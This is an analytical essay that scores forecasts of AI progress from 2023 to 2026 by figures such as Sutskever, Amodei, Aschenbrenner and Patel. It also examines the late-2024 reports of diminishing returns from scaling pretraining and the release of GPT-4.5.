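| Forecaster and date | Result | Means named | Verdict |
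|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, March 2023 | Next-token prediction can surpass people (no date) | Pretraining | AI has surpassed people in parts of mathematics, but with other training too |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, April 2023 | Better models without ever larger ones | Smaller models, several models together, "other ways" | Right for almost two years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, August 2023 | A model that seems like an educated person for an hour, by 2025 or 2026 | Larger runs, with a little reinforcement learning | About right on result and date, too low on reinforcement learning |
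| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster, December 2023 | 70 percent chance of AGI by 2040 | Scaling, better algorithms and chips, if synthetic data or self-play works | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person within two years | None | Wrong |
| Altman, spring 2024 | GPT-5 will be much smarter than GPT-4 | The next generation of models | Right on result, but GPT-5 also relied on training to reason |
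| Kevin Scott, Microsoft, May 2024 | No diminishing returns in sight | More compute | Too vague to score |
| Mira Murati, OpenAI, June 2024 | PhD-level ability at specific tasks in about 18 months | The next generation of models | Right on result and date, but largely through reinforcement learning |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027 | Compute, algorithms and "unhobbling" | Not yet due |

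### Whether prediction can surpass people

The day after GPT-4's release, Sutskever described training a network to predict the next word as "learning a world model", in an interview transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Later that month, Patel raised with him the common objection that a model learning to imitate people can at best match them.

Sutskever replied that predicting people's words well requires working out the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produced them. A model that has done this for many ordinary people might also give a good answer when asked what someone with far greater insight would do, even though no such person appears in the training text. Sutskever expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

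The extrapolation is the weak point, because a model could learn how brilliant people sound without learning to have their ideas. The mathematical results of 2026 came from systems that also had reinforcement learning and a great deal of inference compute, so they can't show how far prediction alone would have gone.

Sutskever told Patel that "this exact paradigm is not quite going to be the AGI form factor", so he was not claiming that pretraining would be sufficient. He expected the next paradigm to combine ideas from the past. He also said that text would run out one day and that developers would need other ways to improve models by then, a warning he repeated more forcefully in late 2024. His best guess was that if AI had produced little economic value by 2030, the reason would be that it was still unreliable and people had to check every answer.

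In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei told Patel that a model that seemed "basically like a generally well educated human" after an hour or so of conversation "could happen in two or three years". He said the main thing that could prevent it was a decision by companies or governments to slow down for safety. He did not think such a model would necessarily be able to take over most AI research or change how the economy works. He suspected that those thresholds would also come within a few years, but was much less definite about them.

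The forecast's two or three years ended between August 2025 and August 2026. Nobody seems to have run the hour-long test, and a model's odd mistakes might still give it away. But by 2025 models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and few generally educated people could match their range of knowledge. The forecast was about right. In a second interview in 2026, Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted the direction that coding took.

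Amodei was less accurate about how this would happen. In 2020 he had thought the best approach might be as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. By 2023 he believed he had underestimated how much models learn from prediction. Models still lost track of long tasks, and he expected reinforcement learning to fix this without much additional compute. Developers went on to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, so his 2020 view was closer to what happened.

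Patel also asked what would explain a plateau if one came. Amodei thought a shortage of text or compute was possible but unlikely. If a much larger model in 2024 turned out no better than its predecessor, whatever the architecture, he would blame the training objective. In a difficult program, a few rare tokens determine whether the code works, but the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of it comes from style and appearance. The model might therefore get better at style and appearance without getting better at those few tokens. The GPT-3 paper, of which Amodei was an author, had raised a similar worry about giving every token equal weight. His fallback was "some kind of RL", which he expected to be slower because someone has to design the objective.

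### Giant models, and returns to scale

In April 2023, Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of giant models was ending and that developers would make models better in other ways, as Meyer (2023) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*. Although this sounds like a rejection of scaling, his point was that capability matters more than the number of parameters, and that smaller models, or several working together, might provide it. He compared the pursuit of more parameters to the race for faster clock speeds in the chips of the 1990s and 2000s, according to The Decoder. Phone chips later became far more powerful than those processors, and almost nobody cares about their clock speed. Altman also acknowledged that parameter counts might still rise, as Futurism's *Bigger, Not Always Better* notes.

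This is compatible with the loss claim. After DeepMind's Chinchilla result, a developer could put much more compute into a model of the same size by training it on more text. Models got smaller for a time. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights at the end of 2024 were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both were smaller than GPT-3 but outscored the original GPT-4. Epoch AI's analyst did not expect models to keep shrinking, and in February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then.

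A year after the MIT event, Altman and his partners at Microsoft again promised large gains from the next model. Altman told students at Stanford that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, and GPT-6 a lot smarter than GPT-5. In May 2024 Microsoft announced a new supercomputer designed to train GPT-4's successor (Lockwood, 2026, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*). Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared the machine that trained GPT-3 to a shark, GPT-4's to an orca and the new one to a whale. He said the industry was nowhere near diminishing returns from more compute.

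Scott presumably meant that each larger run would still bring a large gain in what models can do. That could be true, but he named no measure of those gains, so the results can't settle whether he was right. If he meant reductions in loss, he was already wrong, because under the scaling laws each further reduction takes far more compute than the last.

At Dartmouth College in June 2024, Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and said she expected PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in about a year and a half. One test of this is GPQA, which has questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard even for people with doctorates in other sciences. Specialists score around 80 percent in their own field. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at the time, got just over half right. In December 2024, a year before Murati's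 date, OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent.

Murati had limited the forecast to specific tasks, so multiple-choice questions are a reasonable test of it, though they cover only a small part of what a PhD involves. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, so very little of the rise of more than 30 points came from better prediction of text. OpenAI got most of it by training o3 to reason at length before answering.

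### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in 2024. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays that became the best-known forecast of this period. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI could handle the jobs of AI researchers and engineers by 2027.

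Aschenbrenner started from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, in which he thought models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He split the causes into three parts, measured two of them in orders of magnitude, and extended each to the end of 2027:

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2, possibly 3 |
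| More efficient algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (sum of the above) | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to something like a remote worker |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train an equivalent model in about a minute. Since this increase would be about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, Aschenbrenner expected a similar jump in ability, from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert.

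His best guess is at the optimistic end of his trends. He estimated that compute and algorithms would each contribute half an order of magnitude of growth a year, which adds up to four orders of magnitude over four years. Reaching five requires either the larger estimate for compute, which means a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, or an extra year of growth. The extra year is defensible because OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022.

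The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument. The scaling laws support a claim about loss, and he cited OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores as evidence that abilities are predictable too. Neither is evidence that a second 100,000-fold increase in effective compute would improve abilities as much as the first. He admitted that the comparison with human intelligence was highly imperfect.

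The first two rows concern pretraining, because Aschenbrenner counted only those algorithms that produce better base models for the same compute. Unhobbling is his name for almost everything else, and he defined it as improvements "beyond just training better base models". His examples include:

- **Human feedback.** Raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to an untuned model more than a hundred times larger.
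- **Written-out reasoning.** On mathematics, this could be worth more than ten times the effective compute.
- **Scaffolding, or software that runs a model through a sequence of steps.** GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of the real programming problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench. Devin, a system built around such scaffolding, solved 14 to 23 percent.
- **Longer context.** GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens at once and Gemini 1.5 Pro over a million. This is the borderline case, because developers usually build long context into a model late in pretraining.

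The clearest evidence comes from comparing versions of the same base model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on tasks it had to carry out on its own. The base model completed 5 percent of them and the version OpenAI released completed 20 percent. By 2024, better post-training, tools and scaffolding had raised this to nearly 40 percent. A nearly eightfold improvement without further pretraining is hard to reconcile with the sufficiency claim.

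Aschenbrenner expected unhobbling to turn an expert chatbot into a worker. Models would still have to learn the particulars of a job as a new employee does, use a computer as a person would, and think for much longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while a project lasting months would take millions.

To estimate the value of that last advance, Aschenbrenner used an experiment by Andy Jones, who had predicted the hundredfold training runs in 2020. Jones found that in the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models worked the same way, four more orders of magnitude of inference compute would be worth about three more of pretraining compute, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Nobody knew whether a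 result from Hex would carry over. Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and correct themselves. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason this way.

He also acknowledged that pretraining had limits. Removing duplicates from Common Crawl, a copy of much of the public web, left about 30 trillion tokens, only twice as many as Meta had used for Llama 3. Research suggested that repeating text more than about 16 times brought almost no further improvement. He wrote that without something new, progress would plateau despite the huge investments.

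Aschenbrenner's proposed solution was to do for language what DeepMind had done for Go. Its AlphaGo program first imitated expert players and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. Aschenbrenner thought an equivalent of the second stage would be the key to surpassing human intelligence, whereas Sutskever thought a model trained to imitate people could already surpass them to some extent. Aschenbrenner also suggested that a drop-in remote worker might need base models only somewhat better than GPT-4. If his date proves right, pretraining will therefore have succeeded as a foundation, combined with a great deal of other work.

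### Patel's debate with himself

Patel's *Will scaling work?*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website in December 2023, is the clearest account of the disagreement written at the time. He wrote it as an argument between two invented characters, a believer and a skeptic.

The skeptic's first objection is a shortage of data. Extending the scaling curves suggests that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ FLOP of training, nine orders of magnitude more than the largest models of 2023, and about 100,000 times more text than seems to exist. Models could generate their own training material, as AlphaGo did, but AlphaGo could rely on the rules of Go to determine who had won, and original reasoning has no such test. The skeptic adds that reinforcement learning had so far only brought out abilities that models already had.

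The believer replies that the process could start once a base model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 100. Developers could reward that attempt, raising the success rate to 10 in 100 and then to 90, before moving on to harder problems. The model would not need to judge its own work perfectly, because recognising a good argument is easier than producing one.

The skeptic and the believer also disagree about whether scaling has worked at all. The skeptic argues that tests such as MMLU mostly measure memory, and that models fail at extended work. On SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 1.7 percent of the problems and Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8 percent. The skeptic adds that Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 after using perhaps five times as much compute. The believer blames Google's algorithms, and says a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would still cost less than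 1 percent of the world's annual output.

Patel sided with the believer, but he gave only a 70 percent probability that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040. He thought the approach would be in serious trouble if synthetic data and self-play failed.

The believer's account of reinforcement learning is close to what developers did from late 2024. Within two years the best models were solving most of a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. The skeptic was partly right too, because progress was fastest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Nobody has trained a model with anything near the estimated 10³⁵ FLOP. AI reached research-level mathematics by other means, so the estimate of what pretraining alone would require remains untested.

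### How near AI is to human-level work in late 2026

Of the forecasts of full AGI here, only Musk's has reached its deadline. In April 2024, he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, and in mid-2024 Every reported that he expected it in less than two years. That deadline passed in the spring of 2026. The evidence from the following autumn is mixed, but it is enough to judge his forecast.

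In mathematics, AI had reached a level that few people expected so soon. An OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, counts hundreds of other important results, some on questions that leading researchers had tried to answer for decades. He notes that three years earlier, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers.

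Results differ on ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built from its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI grades their work by the standards it applies to its staff. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

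The next round covered six models, including newer versions of both. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. Two Claude models achieved the best result, working at the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

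Musk was wrong on the date, because an AI smarter than the smartest human should be able to do an analyst's job, and in November 2026 none of these models could. However, one small research organisation's tasks are not a sample of the whole economy, and a model can be very useful without meeting an employer's full standard. Fable's score also rose by 17 points between versions released close together, so the result may not stand for long. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". Altman made a similar distinction in another talk at Stanford, where he said language models could find new knowledge but "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need judgment, according to The Decoder.

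Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year left, and its test is the narrower one of whether AI can do the job of an AI researcher. In July 2025 Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 percent, according to Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, slightly less than in 2023. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

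Some of his evidence comes from inside the laboratories. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 to over $7,000 worth a day during the summer. The OpenAI figure measures use rather than results, and METR's finding covers only tasks that were already clearly defined.

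The other part is an analogy with mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. A laboratory mostly wants to know which change makes training cheaper or the model better, and can find out by experiment. The argument depends on how much of the work consists of well-defined problems with a measurable answer. Patel's analogy leaves out the work of deciding which findings matter, which Epoch AI's models did poorly.

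Patel himself doesn't think current systems can replace office workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published later that month, he says models still lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. The first of Aschenbrenner's three missing advances would address this by letting a model learn a job as a new employee does. Developers have made far more progress on the other two, longer reasoning and computer use.

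Forecasters who follow the subject closely still disagree by more than a decade. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion between Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecasts had held up well, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and thinks it more than 50 percent likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts that probability at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

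## Late 2024: reports of diminishing returns

In May 2024, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company's next model, code-named Orion, would probably be significantly better than GPT-4. In November, reporters began reporting that Orion had disappointed people inside the company, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Sutskever, one of the earliest believers in larger training runs, said that the gains from them had levelled off.

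### What reporters learned, and from whom

In early November, The Information first reported that GPT models were improving more slowly and that OpenAI was developing new techniques to compensate. Within days, Reuters published *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which described delays and disappointing results at several leading laboratories. Bloomberg then published the most detailed account, which NDTV also carried. In December, Seetharaman (2024) described Orion's delays and cost in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*.

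| Model | Reported result | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Orion (OpenAI) | A far smaller gain over GPT-4 than GPT-4's over GPT-3 (The Information) | Employees who had used or tested it |
| Models meant to beat GPT-4, at several laboratories | Delays and disappointing results (Reuters) | Three people |
| Orion | Below the company's target, and weak on coding questions it had not trained on (Bloomberg) | Two people |
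| A new version of Gemini (Google) | Below internal expectations (Bloomberg) | Three people |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | Better than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost should have brought (Bloomberg) | One person |
| Orion | At least two large runs, both short of what researchers had hoped for (Wall Street Journal) | People close to the project |

All these sources were anonymous, and none of the articles gave a loss or a benchmark score for the new models. Some of them may have spoken to more than one reporter, so the four accounts may not be independent. The articles also compared the models with expectations, which may have been unreasonable. In *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024), Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said that people he had talked to at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then.

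Later events confirmed parts of the reporting. Bloomberg's source did not expect OpenAI to release Orion before early 2025, and the company released it that February as GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus.

The reports described continued improvement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal article, said that Orion at its best outperformed OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it. A six-month training run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing alone. "Diminishing returns" here partly meant that the gains were too small for the money, which can be true even when a model improves on every benchmark.

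### Sutskever's change of position

Sutskever was the only prominent researcher to confirm the slowdown to Reuters under his own name. He said, without giving figures, that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said everyone was now looking for the next thing. He had left OpenAI in May to found Safe Superintelligence, and would say only that the company was working on an alternative. The Decoder quotes an earlier complaint of his: "Everyone just says scaling hypothesis. Everyone neglects to ask, what are we scaling?"

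The change was more gradual than it looked. In April 2023 an interviewer asked Sutskever about Altman's remark that the era of giant models was ending. Sutskever suggested that Altman may have meant that easy scaling was over (Stanford eCorner, *The Future of Deep Learning*, 2023). He said early progress had been quick because companies already owned the chips and only had to assign them to a single training run, but now they had to build data centres first. He still thought that a larger network would "of course" be better.

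In December 2024, while accepting an award at NeurIPS for a 2014 paper, Ilya Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He said that better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters would keep increasing compute, but there was only one internet to supply data. He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said the field had reached "peak data" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*).

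A plateau is a measurable result, but Sutskever published no measurement. His forecast that pretraining will end rests on the limited supply of text, so it could be right even if every run so far had gone perfectly. It is hard to score because he gave no date. He still expected superintelligence, which he said would "obviously" come, but he had changed his mind about how to reach it. He suggested that models might generate their own data or compare several answers before choosing one.

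Sutskever had a commercial interest too. Booth points out that Safe Superintelligence had less money and computing power than its rivals, so it stood to gain if enormous training runs stopped being worthwhile. Sutskever was also imprecise about dates. A year later he told Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025.

### The denials

On 14 November Altman posted "there is no wall" on X (O'Toole, 2024, *AI Quotation of the Year*), answering a post in which Marcus said that his predictions of diminishing returns had been right. Altman didn't say whether he meant pretraining or AI progress in general. Four days earlier, an OpenAI employee had been more specific, writing in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute that the traditional scaling laws for pretraining were "absolutely still a thing" and that reasoning models such as o1 had added a second kind of scaling.

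Anthropic told Booth that it had seen no "deviations from scaling laws". Amodei said more in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He thought scaling would probably continue, but said his only reason was that it had continued before. He said developers might run out of data, though he would bet against it, and that models might also stop improving for reasons nobody understood.

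Amodei's best evidence was a coding benchmark. At the start of 2024 the best score on SWE-bench was 3 or 4 percent, and Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet now scored about 50 percent. He guessed that models would reach 90 percent in another year. A year later Anthropic's best model scored about 81 percent on a cleaned-up version of the test, so he was somewhat too optimistic. Sonnet's progress showed that AI was improving quickly, but because Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model, it gave little evidence about whether a larger model would have been worth building.

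The denials and the reports could both be true. Anthropic's statement was about scaling laws, which Amodei applied to post-training and reasoning models as well as to pretraining, while the anonymous employees were judging whether particular large models were good enough. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reports that one speaker at a conference that month said training on huge amounts of internet data had "genuinely hit a wall" but AI progress had not. Amodei, who spoke later, said that nothing he had seen was inconsistent with the past.

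### Returns that were always small

One explanation is that nothing had changed. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws had always described very poor returns, which the usual graphs hide by putting both axes on logarithmic scales. Ord defines accuracy, $a$, as one divided by the loss. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, the compute needed is then

$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

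where $k$ is a constant. Raising accuracy by 10 percent takes 1.1²⁰, or almost seven times, as much compute. The corresponding exponents are 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists seldom see exponents above 3 in methods they consider practical. Better algorithms don't change this, in Ord's view, because they make $k$ smaller and leave the exponent alone.

Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", yet AI still improved impressively. He explains this paradox by arguing that developers had enormous room to spend more. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and companies could afford the increases because even the largest runs had been cheap compared with the possible benefits.

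How poor the returns to scaling look depends on the measure. Ord measures accuracy by the whole loss, including the floor that no model can get below. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, halving only the loss above that floor takes about 90 times the compute, compared with a million times for halving the whole loss under the 2020 law. That is still a large increase in compute, but it is close to the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord considers the Chinchilla results even worse than the 2020 ones because the curve flattens faster than a power law, but a floor would produce that flattening.

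The size of the Orion run matters more for judging the reports, because Orion should have been a smaller step than GPT-4 even if everything had gone well. Employees compared Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3, but Ord estimates that Orion, released as GPT-4.5, used only about ten times GPT-4's compute. Sevilla told Booth that a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's might need a million chips, more than any known cluster had. For a tenfold increase, DeepMind's formula predicts about a third of the fall in loss that it predicts for the step from GPT-3's compute to GPT-4's.

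This could also explain an odd detail in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest of the reports. Staff said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training but ended up only modestly better. A run with ten times GPT-4's compute would already have used two and a half times as much as GPT-4 by that point, so matching GPT-4 was unsurprising, and the rest of training would only increase compute fourfold.

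### A shortage of text

The second explanation is Sutskever's. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much public text people have written and when developers will have used it all. The researchers put the indexed web, the pages search engines can find, at about 510 trillion tokens. They adjusted this figure down because only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough for training once duplicates are removed. They also adjusted it up because a model can learn from the same text several times, which they estimated could make the stock worth up to five times as much.

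Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, summarised the result as about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets then held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Training a model on all of it, with the usual ratio of parameters to tokens, would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 2,500 times the estimate for GPT-4.

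By this estimate, developers in late 2024 were far from running out of public text, but Reuters reported that they had exhausted the easily accessible data. Both can be true because much of the web is harder to collect. Common Crawl, which most open training sets start from, holds about a quarter as much text as the indexed web. Aschenbrenner's much lower figure of 30 trillion tokens was for Common Crawl alone, without duplicates or repetition.

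Developers could also run short of particular kinds of text long before they ran out of text in general. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Booth that the shortage was worst in reasoning and mathematics. Bloomberg's sources partly blamed Orion's weak coding on a lack of code to train on. OpenAI hired people to write new code and solve mathematics problems for Orion while explaining their work, according to the Wall Street Journal passages in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. This is very slow, since a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need more than five months to produce a billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the 13 trillion that outsiders estimate GPT-4 was trained on.

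Models can write text much faster than people, but employees said that pretraining Orion on synthetic data had made it too much like earlier models. Amodei was more hopeful about synthetic data and pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed people at Go without training on any human games. Patel's skeptic had already objected, though, that Go is a special case.

### Failed runs and cheaper gains elsewhere

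Some of the disappointment may have had causes unrelated to scaling laws. Large runs use so many chips that hardware failures are common, and Hu and Tong reported that researchers may not know how good a model is until the run ends, months later. Power shortages had also delayed training. Microsoft had expected Orion around the middle of 2024, but new problems appeared in each large run. More than two dozen senior or long-serving staff also left OpenAI that year, which probably made the work harder.

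Amodei told Fridman that progress had previously seemed to level off because of numerical instability, in which arithmetic errors build up during training and disrupt learning. Progress resumed once researchers fixed the fault. He had seen no sign of such a problem in 2024.

Finally, developers may have turned away from larger runs because other methods improved models more per dollar. Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game, so the ratio for language models could be very different, but even a small fraction of that advantage would change where a company spends its money. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* reports that Amodei expected post-training to cost more than pretraining soon.

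Larger models also faced competition from smaller ones. Anthropic had improved its medium-sized model, Sonnet, until it was better than Opus, the largest Claude 3 model. A new Opus therefore had to beat a cheaper model that was improving every few months. At the November conference, Ali Ghodsi, the head of the software company Databricks, argued that cost made ever larger models impractical, whether or not scaling had hit a wall.

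### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be a forecast of Orion's loss, made from small models before the run, with the actual loss beside it. OpenAI had done this for GPT-4. Each explanation implies a different result:

| Explanation | Actual loss compared with the forecast | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Returns were always small | About equal | Modest gains on most tasks |
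| Too little text | Higher, especially on code and mathematics | Fresh text in those subjects brings the loss back down |
| Failed runs | Higher, with no clear pattern by subject | A repeat of the run without the fault reaches the forecast |
| Cheaper gains elsewhere | About equal | The developer shifts compute to other methods while it could still afford a larger run |

OpenAI has not published such a comparison for Orion. The losses it released in 2026 show that GPT-4.5 predicted the company's code better than GPT-4o did, so pretraining progress had not stopped completely. The losses can't show whether the improvement was as large as OpenAI had forecast.

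More than one of these explanations can be true. A tenfold scale-up was always going to bring a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had, so small returns must account for part of the disappointment. They don't explain why Orion did badly on coding in particular, which a shortage of code explains better. The repeated training problems suggest that some runs also went wrong, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much that affected the results. After o1 showed another way to improve a model, OpenAI had less reason to spend half a billion dollars to identify the cause.

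### Whether this contradicted the defenders

Marcus told Booth that developers had mistaken their curves for mathematical laws, and that "the systems are not meeting them". But nobody had published a loss that missed its curve. The models had fallen short of what people at the companies expected them to be able to do, and the scaling laws do not predict what models can do. Ord made this distinction clearer in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He thinks that adding chips to pretraining is becoming less effective as a way to get more useful models, and is neutral on whether the laws for loss will hold. The laws could hold even while the gains in usefulness shrink.

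For loss, the 2020 formula had forecast diminishing returns from the start, and the reports of 2024 gave no reason to doubt it.

The public promises held up less well. Scott had said in May that the industry was nowhere near diminishing returns. In October, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, which the Wall Street Journal attributed largely to Altman's prediction that GPT-5 would be a "significant leap forward". Both men encouraged people to expect another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI did not yet have the compute for one. By then some executives had become more careful. Amodei said on Fridman's podcast that scaling laws were only "empirical regularities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likewise said that they were not physical laws (Fortune, 2025).

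The ability claim held in its general form, since even the anonymous critics agreed that Orion and the new Opus were better than their predecessors. The stronger expectation, that every new generation would bring a leap as large as the last, failed. The sufficiency claim lost support among the developers who could afford the largest runs and so were best placed to test it. They were putting more of their effort into other methods. On 20 December, the day the Wall Street Journal described Orion's troubles, OpenAI announced o3, a product of those methods.

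## February 2025: GPT-4.5 as the test of a larger run

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, so outsiders could test the model that had reportedly disappointed its makers. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presents it as an example of scaling "unsupervised learning", the company's term for pretraining. OpenAI used more compute and data, and also improved the architecture and training algorithm. The post contrasts this approach with training a model to reason at length before it answers, as OpenAI had done with o1 and o3-mini. GPT-4.5 was not trained to do this, so it is the best public evidence of what a larger pretraining run could do without reasoning training.

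GPT-4.5's results reflect its post-training as well as its larger pretraining run. According to its system card (OpenAI, 2025), the model also went through instruction tuning and RLHF, partly with new methods that used data from smaller models. In 2023 OpenAI published exam scores for GPT-4's base model, but its launch post for GPT-4.5 covers only the finished model.

### Ten times GPT-4's compute

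OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to the model, put it at ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. In passages that Lockwood transcribed from a video about the run, OpenAI's staff also say they were aiming for "another 10x jump". They add that each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number stands for a tenfold one. The name therefore fits the size of the run, although two former employees told Fortune that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but 'Orion's' capabilities already lag competitors*).

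Hardware estimates are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, that comes to between 1 × 10²⁶ and 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 5 to 22 times GPT-4's compute. At Epoch AI's prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The low end of each range combines all the low estimates and the high end combines all the high ones, so the true values are probably nearer the middle.

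OpenAI had no single cluster large enough for the run, so it connected several, which required changes to the software it had used for GPT-4. Staff said in the video that the run started well below the expected speed and that they fixed problems during training. One bug crashed the program only once every hundred or thousand steps, so it would have been easy to ignore. They also said that about half the time, something that looked bad turned out to be fine.

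Two of the team's remarks bear on the explanations for Orion's troubles. They said that GPT-4 had been limited mainly by compute, but that with GPT-4.5 they were "much more data bound" for some kinds of data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* also reports the team's estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn the same thing. They also said that the loss on held-out text was still predictable. OpenAI had published a forecast for GPT-4 but published none for GPT-4.5 to support this, though its later figures show a lower loss for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o.

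### Where scale helped

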